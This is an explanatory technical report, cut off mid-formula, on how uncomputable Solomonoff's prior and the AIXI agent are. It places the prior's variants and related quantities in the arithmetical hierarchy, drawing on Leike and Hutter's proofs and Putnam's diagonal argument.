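# How uncomputable is AIXI? AIXI and related universal agents in the arithmetical hierarchy

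## What is AIXI, and how can one uncomputable thing be harder than another?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings, learns about them by acting, and chooses its actions to maximise its expected reward. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, published the definition in 2000 and developed it in detail in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). AIXI combines two older theories, expected reward maximisation and Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff induction provides the agent's initial beliefs by assigning a prior probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more weight on hypotheses that need only a short program.

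No program can carry out this definition, so AIXI serves as an ideal against which to compare agents that do run. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still uses it this way, placing "Universal AI", the theory to which AIXI belongs, at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence that passes through human-level and superhuman systems. But uncomputable problems differ greatly in difficulty. For some uncomputable quantities, a program can converge on the right answer but never signals that it has arrived, while for others no such program exists. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how uncomputable AIXI and its close relatives are, and Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the results to further agents. Both use the arithmetical hierarchy, which the logicians Stephen Kleene and Andrzej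 Mostowski devised independently in the 1940s, to measure uncomputability.

### The agent, its environment and its reward

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. A robot's actions might drive its motors, its observations might come from cameras, and its rewards might come from a human supervisor. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy π assigns an action to every possible history, including histories that would never arise from following the policy.

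In Hutter's setting, the next percept may depend on the whole history, whereas most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the latest percept contains everything relevant to the future. A single bad action may also do damage that no later action can repair.

An environment ν gives a probability $\nu(e_1 \ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_t)$ for each sequence of percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1 \ldots a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so ν assigns them no probabilities. Percepts up to step $t$ must not depend on actions after step $t$.

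An infinite stream of rewards can add up to infinity, and then there is nothing to maximise. A discount function γ prevents this. It attaches to step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \geq 0$, and the weights must have a finite sum. The tail sum

$$\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} + \ldots$$

measures how much weight remains from step $t$ on. The most common choice is geometric: $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant γ below 1, which makes $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9, less than one per cent of the remaining weight lies more than 44 steps ahead. Another choice gives weight 1 to every step up to a fixed lifetime $m$ and weight 0 to everything later, so that $\Gamma_t = 0$ once the lifetime is over.

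The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a given history, is the expected discounted sum of the rewards still to come, rescaled by the tail sum:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \ldots\big]$$

(and 0 when $\Gamma_t = 0$). A policy is optimal for ν if it attains the highest possible value after every history, not only from the first step.

This report assumes throughout that the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the discount function is computable and has a finite sum. (In their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter assume slightly less about the discount function, only that a program can approximate it from below.) The bounds on reward and discount keep every value between 0 and 1. Because the action and percept sets are finite, only finitely many deterministic policies differ within the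 first $t$ steps. Together, these assumptions guarantee that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, by a theorem of Tor Lattimore and Hutter. Leike remarks that one can usually shift and rescale rewards without changing which policies are optimal, but that the computability results require nonnegative rewards.

### Beliefs built out of programs

A theory that treats every program as a hypothesis has to allow for programs that stop producing output. Suppose a program prints 0 and then reads one random bit. If the bit is 1, it prints 1 forever, and if the bit is 0, it loops forever without printing anything more. Its output begins with 0 with probability 1, with 01 with probability one half, and with 00 with probability 0. The probabilities of 01 and 00 add up to only one half, and the missing half is the probability that no symbol follows the first 0.

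A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities to finite strings that permits such losses:

$$\nu(x) \;\geq\; \sum_{a} \nu(xa) \quad \text{for every string } x,$$

where $a$ runs over the symbols of the alphabet and the empty string has probability at most 1. If equality holds everywhere, ν is a probability measure in the ordinary sense. When an environment loses probability in this way, Leike and Hutter read the loss informally as the chance that the environment ends. The phrase "expected reward" then has two possible readings, which differ over rewards received before an ending.

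Solomonoff's prior M is the central example of a semimeasure. Its definition uses a universal monotone Turing machine U. "Monotone" means that U reads its input from left to right and writes output that it can never take back; "universal" means that it can imitate any other machine of the kind, given a suitable opening stretch of input. Feed U an endless supply of fair coin flips. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x:

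$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over the inputs $p$ on which U prints a string that begins with x and from which one cannot drop the last bit without losing that property. Here |p| is the length of $p$ in bits. A short program adds a lot to the sum and a long one adds little, which is how the preference for simple explanations enters.

M is lower semicomputable, which means that some program produces nondecreasing values that converge to M(x). The program runs more and more inputs $p$ for more and more steps and adds $2^{-|p|}$ whenever one of them finishes printing x.

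M only predicts. An agent needs beliefs about how the world responds to its actions, and Hutter's universal mixture ξ supplies them. Consider all lower semicomputable environments. They form a list, since one can list all the machines that generate them, and each gets a positive weight $w_\nu$, with total at most 1. The mixture is the weighted sum

$$\xi(e_1 \ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_t) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_1 \ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_t).$$

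The usual weight $w_\nu$ is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that prints ν's place in the list. Learning needs no separate rule, because ν's share of the sum shrinks when ν gave a low probability to the percepts that occurred, and the environments that predicted well come to dominate. For every ν in the list, ξ gives any sequence of percepts at least $w_\nu$ times the probability that ν gives it.

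The list includes environments that can end because no program can separate the programs that never get stuck from all the others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the mixture ξ over this wider class is itself lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class.

Unlike M, ξ is not a semimeasure over the joint record of actions and percepts, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Treating the two alike here causes errors. Appending an action to a history doesn't change the probability of the percepts so far, so with four available actions, the probabilities of the extended histories add up to four times the original. In a semimeasure, that sum can't exceed the original probability.

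### AIMU, AINU and AIXI

The agents in this theory differ only in what they take the environment to be. AIMU has an optimal policy for a known environment μ that is computable and never ends, so μ is a true probability measure for every sequence of actions. AINU is optimal for a single lower semicomputable environment ν, which may end. AIXI is optimal for the mixture ξ. Hutter formed each name from "AI" and the spelt-out Greek letter of the environment, so ξ becomes "XI".

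AIMU and AIXI are both special cases of AINU, because μ and ξ are both lower semicomputable environments. AIXI is not a special case of AIMU, because ξ is not a measure, since its probabilities can sum to less than 1. If every AINU has an optimal policy at or below a certain level of difficulty, so does AIXI. But a proof that some AINU is very hard may rely on an environment constructed for the purpose, and such a proof doesn't show that AIXI is as hard.

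"AIXI" also refers to a family of agents, because the weights in ξ depend on the choice of universal machine and the definition permits either action when two have exactly equal value. Some of the hardness theorems hold for every universal machine, and others hold only for a specially built one.

### From halting to the arithmetical hierarchy

Number all programs, and ask whether program $n$ halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this correctly for every $n$. Yet the question has a simple form:

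$$\text{program } n \text{ halts} \iff \exists k:\ \text{program } n \text{ halts within } k \text{ steps}.$$

A computer can check the part after the colon by running program $n$ for $k$ steps and looking at the result. A set is Σ1 if it can be defined by putting one "there exists" in front of a computable test like this. If the answer is yes, trying larger and larger values of $k$ will eventually confirm it, but if the answer is no, the search goes on forever without settling the question.

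Now ask whether program $n$ halts on every input:

$$\forall x\ \exists k:\ \text{program } n \text{ halts on input } x \text{ within } k \text{ steps}.$$

This is a Π2 definition, meaning that it has two alternating quantifiers with "for all" first. Running the program can't confirm either answer. However many inputs it has halted on, it may run forever on the next, and if it is still running on some input, it may yet halt.

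In general, a set of numbers is Σn if one can define it with $n$ alternating quantifiers, starting with "there exists", followed by a computable test. It is Πn if its complement is Σn, or equivalently if one can define it the same way but starting with "for all". It is Δn if it is both Σn and Πn. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can encode a pair, and quantifiers with a fixed bound don't count, because a program can check finitely many cases.

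| Level | Quantifiers | Example: the set of all $n$ for which |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | none | program $n$ halts within 1,000 steps |
| Σ1 | ∃ | program $n$ halts |
| Π1 | ∀ | program $n$ never halts |
| Σ2 | ∃∀ | program $n$ runs for ever on at least one input |
| Π2 | ∀∃ | program $n$ halts on every input |
| Σ3 | ∃∀∃ | program $n$ halts on all inputs with finitely many exceptions |

A definition with few quantifiers gives only an upper bound on difficulty, because a simpler definition might exist. For a lower bound, one shows that the set is hard for a level, meaning that for every set in that level, some program translates membership in that set into membership in this one. For example, the set of programs that halt on every input is hard for Π2. Let A be any Π2 set, so that $n$ is in A exactly when for every $k$ there is an $i$ with $S(n,k,i)$, where S is a computable test. Given $n$, we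 can write a program that takes $k$ as input and tries $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ until $S(n,k,i)$ holds. This program halts on every input exactly when $n$ is in A. A method for deciding whether programs halt on every input could therefore be used to decide any Π2 set. A set that belongs to a level and is also hard for it is called complete for that level.

### Oracles

We can also describe how hard a problem is by what outside help would be enough to solve it. An oracle for a set is an imaginary device that correctly answers, in one step, any question about whether something is in the set. A computer with an oracle for the halting problem can search for an input on which program $n$ runs forever. It asks the oracle about input 0, then 1, then 2, and stops at the first "does not halt". The computer can therefore confirm that a program doesn't halt on some input, and the set of such programs is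 Σ2.

Emil Post proved that this match is general. By Post's theorem, a set is Σn exactly when a machine with an oracle for a Σ(n−1)-complete set can list its members. It follows that a set is Δn exactly when a machine with that oracle can decide membership in it. The machine lists the set and its complement side by side and waits for the number in question to appear in one of the lists.

There are infinitely many levels. Turing proved that no program solves the halting problem by taking any supposed solution and constructing a program that does the opposite of what the solution predicts. The same proof works for machines with an oracle, so a machine with a halting oracle cannot decide which machines with a halting oracle halt. That question is Σ2-complete. Machines with an oracle for that question have a halting problem of their own, one level higher.

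One uncomputable problem can be harder than another in the sense that a computer with a halting oracle could decide every Δ2 question but still couldn't decide whether a given program halts on every input.

### Guesses that converge

A program can solve Δ2 problems without a halting oracle if it is allowed to change its guess finitely many times, as long as it ends on the right one. For the halting problem, the guessing program says "does not halt" while the given program is still running and switches to "halts" if it stops, so the guess changes at most once.

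A set with such a program is limit computable, and the limit computable sets are exactly the Δ2 sets. If the guesses converge, then $x$ belongs to the set exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", which is a Σ2 definition. Equivalently, for every stage there is a later one at which the guess is "yes", which is a Π2 definition. For the other direction, suppose that a machine with a halting oracle decides the set. We can replace the oracle with a stand-in that at stage $s$ returns "halts" only for programs that have halted within $s$ steps. On any given $x$ the original machine makes finitely many queries, so from some stage on the stand-in answers all of them correctly and the machine's output is correct.

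There is no signal that the last change has happened. If a program could compute, for each $x$, a stage after which the guess never changes, we could run the guesses up to that stage and read off the answer, so the set would be decidable. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives this argument in a general form and traces computation in the limit to work by Shoenfield, Putnam and Gold between 1959 and 1967. Leike and Hutter compare a limit computation to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment for a provisional answer. Δ2 is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach in this way. Above that level, some form of halting oracle is unavoidable.

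### Where functions and policies belong

The hierarchy ranks sets of whole numbers, but M and the value of a policy are real numbers. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) classify real-valued functions by the kind of approximation a program can compute. The following table lists their classes and adds approximation from above.

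| Class of the function f | Level | What some program produces for each x |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Δ1 | a value within any margin of error that one names in advance |
| Lower semicomputable | Σ1 | values that never decrease and converge to f(x) |
| Upper semicomputable | Π1 | values that never increase and converge to f(x) |
| Limit computable | Δ2 | values that converge to f(x), with no margin of error at any stage |

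Wyeth and colleagues call the first class "estimable" because many authors use "computable" loosely. A function that is both lower and upper semicomputable is computable, because one can run the two approximations until they are close enough. Higher levels repeat the pattern with oracles. A function is Σ2 if a machine with a halting oracle can approximate it from below, and Δ3 if such a machine can produce approximations that converge to it.

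A policy must be encoded as a set of whole numbers before it can be placed in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter represent a deterministic policy $π$ as the set of all pairs $(h, a)$ in which $π$ takes action $a$ after history $h$, and they encode each pair as one whole number. A policy is Π2-hard if one could answer any Π2 question by computing a suitable history and looking up the action the policy takes after it.

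If an agent has a fixed finite lifetime, only finitely many histories matter, so its policy is a finite table. Every finite table is computable, even if nobody knows its entries. For finite lifetimes, Leike and Hutter therefore classify the function that takes the lifetime $m$ as input and returns a policy optimal for that $m$.

Under this encoding, a policy that is Σn or Πn is automatically Δn, because exactly one action is correct after each history. "π takes $a$ after $h$" is true exactly when "π takes $a'$ after $h$" is false for every other action $a'$. If the original statement is Σn, each of these denials is Πn, and finitely many Πn statements joined by "and" make a Πn statement. The policy therefore has both a Σn and a Πn definition. The same reasoning works if we start from Πn. At the lowest level, this gives a procedure for finding the correct action. If a program can list the correct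 pairs, we can wait for the one that begins with $h$. If a program can only list the incorrect pairs, we can cross out actions until one is left, which will happen because there are only finitely many. This is why the levels given for policies in the literature are all Δ levels, with hardness for some Σ or Π level as the lower bound.

### Values that lie exactly on a threshold

The original papers define the level of a real-valued function differently from this report. Leike and Hutter give f the level of the set of pairs (x, q), with q rational, for which f(x) > q, so f is limit computable if this set is Δ2. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it matters when f(x) equals q.

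Let $W_n$ be the set of numbers that program $n$ lists as it runs, and let

$$f(n) = 2^{-|W_n|},$$

where $|W_n|$ is the number of members and f(n) is 0 if $W_n$ is infinite. A program converges to f(n) from above without difficulty. It runs program $n$, counts the different numbers listed so far, and after each new one halves its estimate. So f is upper semicomputable, and limit computable, in the sense of converging guesses. But f(n) > 0 holds exactly when $W_n$ is finite, and that question is Σ2-complete. To see this, take again a Π2 set A with its test S. Build a program that searches for an $i$ that passes the test for $k = 0$, lists the number 0 when it finds one, goes on to $k = 1$, and so on. It lists infinitely many numbers exactly when $n$ is in A. (Leike uses a program of this construction in his thesis, in a proof about a variant of the universal prior.) Infinity is therefore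 Π2-complete and finiteness Σ2-complete. The set of pairs with f(n) > q is not Δ2, and by the definition in the papers f is not limit computable.

The same example shows that, under the threshold definition, the sum of two limit computable functions may not be limit computable. The values of f + √2 are always irrational, so they never equal a rational q, and converging guesses end up on the correct side of every threshold. The function f + √2 is therefore limit computable by either definition, and so is the constant 2 − √2. Their sum is f + 2, which exceeds 2 exactly when $W_n$ is finite, so it fails the threshold definition just as f does. Leike and Hutter rely on a lemma that sums of limit computable functions are limit computable. The lemma is false if read literally, with thresholds, but true with converging guesses. Leike's proof of the companion statement for quotients uses converging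 guesses.

From here on, the level of a real-valued function refers to convergence of guesses. Much of the theory relies on two facts about comparisons under this convention. If f and g are limit computable, then "f(x) > g(y)" is Σ2, because it holds exactly when there is a gap between the two numbers and a stage after which the guesses for f(x) stay above the gap and the guesses for g(y) stay below it. Its negation, "f(x) ≤ g(y)", is therefore Π2. For policies, the choice of definition makes no difference, because a policy's output is one of finitely many actions and guesses at it can converge only by becoming constant.

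## How far from computable is the universal prior?

Solomonoff's prior M is easier to place in the arithmetical hierarchy than AIXI because it involves no actions or rewards. M is Σ1, just above the computable functions. But prediction uses ratios of M's values, and these ratios are harder to compute than M itself. Leike and Hutter worked out the levels of M and three variants in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), and revised the proofs in a journal paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017). All strings below are binary.

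### A sequence on which a computable prior must fail

Write M(b | x) = M(xb)/M(x) for the probability that the bit b comes next after the string x. The division is safe because U can print any given string on some input, so M(x) is never 0. Now build an infinite sequence $z_1 z_2 z_3 \ldots$ one bit at a time, always choosing a bit that M considers no more likely than not:

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M(1 \mid z_1 \ldots z_{t-1}) > \tfrac12, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

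The probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to at most 1, so the chosen bit has probability at most one half. Multiplying these probabilities gives $M(z_1 \ldots z_t) \leq 2^{-t}$.

M isn't computable. If it were, a program could print the sequence $z_1 z_2 \ldots$, and since U can imitate any machine, some finite input $p$ would make U print it too. Every stream of coin flips that begins with $p$ would then produce the sequence, so $M(z_1 \ldots z_t)$ would be at least $2^{-|p|}$ for every $t$. But $M(z_1 \ldots z_t)$ is at most $2^{-t}$, which is smaller than $2^{-|p|}$ once $t$ exceeds the length of $p$.

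The step that chooses the less probable bit needs more care than Leike and Hutter give it. A program that can compute two real numbers to any accuracy still can't always determine whether the first is larger, because they may be equal. It can avoid this problem by computing the probability of each bit to within 0.05 and choosing the bit with the smaller estimate. At least one of the true probabilities is at most 0.5, so the smaller estimate is at most 0.55 and the true probability of the chosen bit is at most 0.6. Then $M(z_1 \ldots z_t) \leq 0.6^t$, which still tends to 0. If $p$ is 1,000 bits long, the contradiction appears at bit 1,357 instead of bit 1,001.

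Hilary Putnam published this kind of argument in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's theory appeared. He was attacking Rudolf Carnap's project of defining, by a formula, how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2016), restates it for bit sequences. Putnam placed two demands on a probability assignment P. On every computable sequence, P should from some point on always give the true next bit a probability above one half. And P itself should be effective, which in the simplest version means computable. No P meets both demands, because a program that can compute P can print a sequence whose next bit is always the one that P does not favour. (A later section takes up what philosophers have concluded from this, and another turns the sequence into an environment that defeats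 any computable version of AIXI.)

M meets the first demand. To prove this, let $x_1 x_2 x_3 \ldots$ be any computable sequence and $p$ an input on which U prints it. As $t$ grows, $M(x_1 \ldots x_t)$ never rises, and it never drops below $2^{-|p|}$. It starts at 1 and at least halves each time M gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, so that can happen at most $|p|$ times. One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that the prime-numbered positions are red. If U needs 500 bits of input to print the sequence with 1 at the prime positions and 0 elsewhere, M gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most 500 times. The probability of the true next bit also tends to 1, because it is the ratio of successive values of $M(x_1 \ldots x_t)$, which converges to a positive limit. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M's predictions also converge, with probability 1,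 when a computable probability measure generates the sequence.

M is guaranteed to learn every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. The construction still yields a sequence $z$ that M predicts badly forever. A machine with a halting oracle can compute M to any accuracy and carry out the construction with the 0.05 margin, so $z$ is at level Δ2.

Enlarging the class of hypotheses to include semimeasures makes a prior like M possible. Sterkenburg compares this step to admitting partial functions in computability theory. No program can list all the computable functions that are defined on every input. If one could list them as $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, then $g(i) = f_i(i) + 1$ would be another such function, yet it would differ from every function in the list. If we also admit functions that are undefined on some inputs, a program can list them all, and the contradiction disappears because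 $f_i(i)$ may be undefined. Similarly, no program can list all the computable measures. If one could, the weighted sum of the list would be a computable measure that learns every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. However, a program can list the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and their weighted sum is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

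Let φ(x, k) be the total weight of the inputs on which the universal machine has printed x by stage k of the procedure that approximates M(x) from below. No program can also approximate M(x) from above, since that would make M computable.

The upper bounds are missing because some programs get stuck. If U printed forever on all inputs except a set of probability 0, M would be a measure, and its values for all strings of the same length as x would add up to 1. Subtracting lower bounds for the other strings from 1 would then give an upper bound on M(x), making M computable. Since M is not computable, every universal machine must get stuck with positive probability.

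### Predictions are harder than the prior

A predictor needs M(b | x), which a program can approximate by dividing φ(xb, k) by φ(x, k), guessing 0 until the denominator is positive. Both terms converge and the denominator's limit is positive, so the quotient converges to M(b | x), and conditional M is therefore limit computable. But the quotient can go down as well as up, even though both terms only increase.

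A small example shows this. Suppose that three inputs finish in the following order. The input 001, with weight 1/8, prints 01. The input 01, with weight 1/4, prints 00. The input 1, with weight 1/2, prints 01. The estimate of M(1 | 0) = M(01)/M(0) then changes like this:

| Input just finished | Output | Estimate of M(01) | Estimate of M(0) | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
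| 01 | 00 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 01 | 5/8 | 7/8 | 5/7 |

Only the inputs that begin with 000 remain, and they have a total weight of 1/8. If they all print 01, the final quotient will be 3/4, and if they all print 00, it will be 5/8, so the answer lies in the interval between 5/8 and 3/4. On a universal machine, this kind of interval never shrinks to a point, because some of the unfinished weight belongs to inputs on which U is stuck, and no program can identify them all.

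Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on Putnam's argument, that no program can compute steadily improving lower bounds that converge to M(b | x). The difficulty is therefore not specific to the method of dividing two rising numbers.

Suppose that a program could approximate M(0 | x) from below for every x. Consider the empty string, 0, 00, 000 and so on, and improve the lower bounds for all of them in parallel until one rises above 1/2. This must happen eventually, since the sequence 000… is computable and M's probability for the next 0 tends to 1 along it. Say that it happens after $n_0$ zeros. Write down those zeros and then a 1. Now repeat the search, adding zeros to the string obtained so far, until M again gives the next 0 a probability above 1/2, and write another 1. The search always ends, because any finite string followed by zeros for ever is a computable sequence. The result is

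$$0^{n_0}\,1\,0^{n_1}\,1\,0^{n_2}\,1 \ldots$$

where $0^n$ stands for $n$ zeros. A program can print this sequence, because each search takes a finite time. Yet just before every 1, M gives 0 a probability above one half and so gives the 1 less than one half. This happens infinitely often, although on a computable sequence it can happen at most $|p|$ times.

The first construction required finding the less probable next bit under M at every step, which takes both upper and lower bounds. Here a lower bound is enough, because we can keep writing zeros until M assigns a high probability to 0. Putnam's original version of his second demand was already weaker than computability. It required only that, for any computable sequence and any starting point, one can compute how many more bits of the sequence are enough to raise the probability of its next bit above one half. If conditional M were lower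 semicomputable, it would meet this demand.

Conditional M isn't upper semicomputable either. When x is the empty string, the conditional probability of a continuation y is M(y), and no program can produce upper bounds that converge to it. Conditional M is therefore Δ2 but neither Σ1 nor Π1.

Leike and Hutter originally gave a different proof that conditional M is not lower semicomputable. They used an infinite sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, although the probabilities M gives to the repetitions don't converge to 1. (The odd-numbered bits can't follow a computable pattern, or M's probabilities for all the bits would converge to 1.) If conditional M were lower semicomputable, so would be the semimeasure ν that uses M's predictions for the odd-numbered bits and gives probability 1 to each repetition. M would then always be at least some positive constant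 times ν. But the ratio of M to ν along the sequence is the product of the probabilities M gives to the repetitions, which tends to 0. In their journal paper, Leike and Hutter replaced this argument with Sterkenburg's, which they call simpler and more elegant.

### Two ways to deal with the missing probability

M loses probability whenever U gets stuck, and there are two ways to obtain a proper probability measure from it. Solomonoff's normalisation rescales M at every step, so that the probabilities of the next bit add up to 1:

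$$M_{\text{norm}}(xb) = M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)},$$

with value 1 for the empty string. It keeps the ratio between M(x0) and M(x1) and shares out the missing probability in that proportion. Take the earlier example of a program that prints 0, then either prints 1 for ever or gets stuck, each with probability one half. If we normalise its output probabilities in this way, 01 gets probability 1 instead of 1/2, and the possibility of getting stuck no longer counts.

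$M_{\text{norm}}$ is limit computable, because one obtains it from M by finitely many multiplications and divisions. It is never smaller than M, since each step divides by $M(x0) + M(x1)$, which is at most M(x). The bound of $2^{-|p|}$ therefore also holds for $M_{\text{norm}}$, and the adversarial sequence shows that it isn't computable. It is neither lower nor upper semicomputable, because the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to exactly 1, so bounds from one side would give bounds from the other and make it computable.

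The second way is to count only the inputs on which U prints for ever. Leike and Hutter call the result the measure mixture and trace it to a paper by Péter Gács from 1983. Its definition is

$$\overline{M}(x) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \sum_{|y| = n} M(xy).$$

The sum for a given $n$ is the probability that U prints x and at least $n$ more bits. As $n$ grows, every input on which U stops printing eventually drops out, leaving the probability that the output begins with x and never ends. After x, an endless output must continue with either 0 or 1, so $\overline{M}(x)$ equals $\overline{M}(x0) + \overline{M}(x1)$ exactly. $\overline{M}$ falls short of a probability measure only because its value on the empty string, $\overline{M}(\epsilon)$, is the probability that U prints forever, which is less than 1. Normalising $\overline{M}$ therefore means dividing every value by $\overline{M}(\epsilon)$.

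The next table gives the levels Leike and Hutter found for the four versions. The last column lists the machines for which they proved the lower bounds (the upper bounds hold for all of them).

| Version | Probability of x | Probability of y after x | Lower bounds proved for |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1, not Δ1 | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 | every universal machine |
| $M_{\text{norm}}$ | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 | every universal machine |
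| $\overline{M}$ | Π2, not Δ2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 | specially built machines |
| $\overline{M}_{\text{norm}}$ | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 | specially built machines |

The conditionals used for prediction are limit computable whether or not M is normalised. Normalising the measure mixture does not change its conditionals, because the constant $\overline{M}(\epsilon)$ cancels when one value is divided by another.

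### Why leaving out the stuck programs makes the prior harder

The measure mixture $\overline{M}$ removes hypotheses from the prior M, but computing it requires information about the whole future of a computation. A program that approximates M(x) can add the weight of an input as soon as U has printed x on it. To include the same input in $\overline{M}(x)$, the program would have to know that U will go on printing for ever. This is a Π2 condition, since for every $n$ there must be a stage at which U has printed $n$ more bits, and no finite run can confirm or refute it.

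A machine with a halting oracle can approximate $\overline{M}(x)$ from above. For each $n$, it can compute the sum in the definition to any accuracy, by asking whether the lower bounds ever exceed a given number. The sums fall as $n$ grows, and their limit is $\overline{M}(x)$, which is therefore Π2. The quantifiers also show this directly. For a rational number q,

$$\overline{M}(x) \geq q \iff \forall n\ \forall q' < q\ \exists k: \sum_{|y| = n} \varphi(xy, k) > q'.$$

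Leike and Hutter use a simpler formula for $\overline{M}(x) > q$, which can be wrong only when $\overline{M}(x)$ is exactly q. The conditional and normalised versions are quotients of such functions, so a machine with a halting oracle can compute approximations that converge to them, which makes them Δ3.

To show that $\overline{M}$ can be harder than M, Leike and Hutter build a universal machine U′ whose probability of printing forever encodes a set A that is Π2 but not Δ2, with its computable test S as before. For each $n$, a program $p_n$ first prints $n + 1$ ones and then a zero, written $1^{n+1}0$. It then searches for an $i$ that passes the test S(n, k, i) for $k = 0$, then for $k = 1$ and so on, and prints another 0 after each success. It therefore prints forever exactly when $n$ is in A. U′ runs $p_n$ when its input begins with $1^{n+1}0$, which happens with probability $2^{-n-2}$.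 When the input begins with 00 or 01, U′ runs the old machine U on the rest, and in the 01 case it flips every bit of the output. U′ is universal because it can still imitate any machine through the prefix 00.

Compare the strings $1^{n+1}0$ and $0^{n+1}1$, which are mirror images of each other. Whatever U contributes to one of them directly, it contributes to the other through the flipped copy, and both copies have weight 1/4. The contributions of U to the two strings are therefore equal, and they cancel when we subtract. All the special programs print a 1 first, so none of them contributes to $0^{n+1}1$, and only $p_n$ can contribute to $1^{n+1}0$. Hence, for the mixture of U′,

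$$\overline{M}(1^{n+1}0) - \overline{M}(0^{n+1}1) = \begin{cases} 2^{-n-2} & \text{if } n \in A, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For M on the same machine, the difference is $2^{-n-2}$ for every $n$, because $p_n$ prints $1^{n+1}0$ whether or not $n$ is in A.

If $\overline{M}$ were limit computable on U′, we could compute successive guesses at the difference and answer "in A" whenever the current guess is above $2^{-n-3}$, which is halfway between the two possible values. The answers would eventually settle on the right one, so A would be Δ2, contrary to the choice of A. The same test works for the normalised mixture, because dividing by $\overline{M}(\epsilon)$, which is less than 1, only makes a positive difference larger. Since the normalised mixture is a measure, bounds from one side would again give bounds from the other. If it were Σ2 or Π2, it would therefore be Δ2, which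 we have just ruled out. The conditional probabilities include the normalised mixture as the case where x is empty, so they are at least as hard to compute.

### Which machines these bounds cover

The proofs of the lower bounds for M and $M_{\text{norm}}$ use only the fact that U can imitate other machines, so these bounds hold for every universal machine. The proof for the other two versions depends on the special programs and the flipped copy of U. Leike and Hutter list as an open question whether the lower bounds for these two versions hold for every universal machine.

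For $\overline{M}$ itself, the bound does extend to every universal machine, and it is enough to look at the single number $\overline{M}(\epsilon)$, the probability that U prints for ever. Let T be a machine that counts the ones before the first zero in its input, calls the count $n$, and then runs the same searches as $p_n$, printing a 0 after each success. It prints for ever with probability

$$\alpha = \sum_{n \in A} 2^{-n-1},$$

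a number whose binary digits record which numbers belong to A. Since U is universal, it imitates T whenever its input begins with a certain string $s$. Therefore

$$\overline{M}(\epsilon) = 2^{-|s|}\,\alpha + r,$$

where $r$ is the probability that the input doesn't begin with $s$ and U prints for ever. A machine with a halting oracle can approximate both α and $r$ from above, for the same reason that it can approximate $\overline{M}$. If $\overline{M}$ were limit computable, the machine could also compute the total to any accuracy. Subtracting upper bounds on $r$ from the total would then give lower bounds on α. With bounds on α from both sides, the machine could read off its binary digits and decide membership in A. (The digits are unambiguous, because A is neither finite nor missing only finitely many numbers.) A would then be Δ2, which it isn't.

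This argument doesn't cover the normalised mixture, whose total is 1 on every machine, or the conditional probabilities, in which the total cancels. A predictor would use these quantities, but on the specially built machines no ordinary program produces guesses that converge to them. By contrast, the conditionals of M and $M_{\text{norm}}$ are limit computable on every universal machine.

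## How hard is AIXI's value function, and why does its definition matter?

AIXI chooses actions by comparing their values under the mixture ξ. Some environments in ξ can end, and the value function's level in the arithmetical hierarchy depends on whether its definition counts rewards received before the end. Hutter's 2005 definition for agents without a fixed lifetime discards these rewards. Leike and Hutter showed that discarding them makes the value harder to compute and can make the agent pick the worse of two actions.

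### Two ways of adding up rewards

Let $h$ be a history of $t-1$ steps, and write ν(h) for the probability that ν gives to the percepts in $h$ when the agent takes the actions in $h$. The recursive value V multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching the step that pays it:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t\,\nu(h)} \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \sum_{h'} \gamma_k r_k\, \nu(h').$$

Here $h'$ runs over the extensions of $h$ to $k$ steps in which the agent follows π, and $r_k$ is the last reward in $h'$. The name comes from an equation that expresses V through its own later values. If π takes action $a$ after $h$, then

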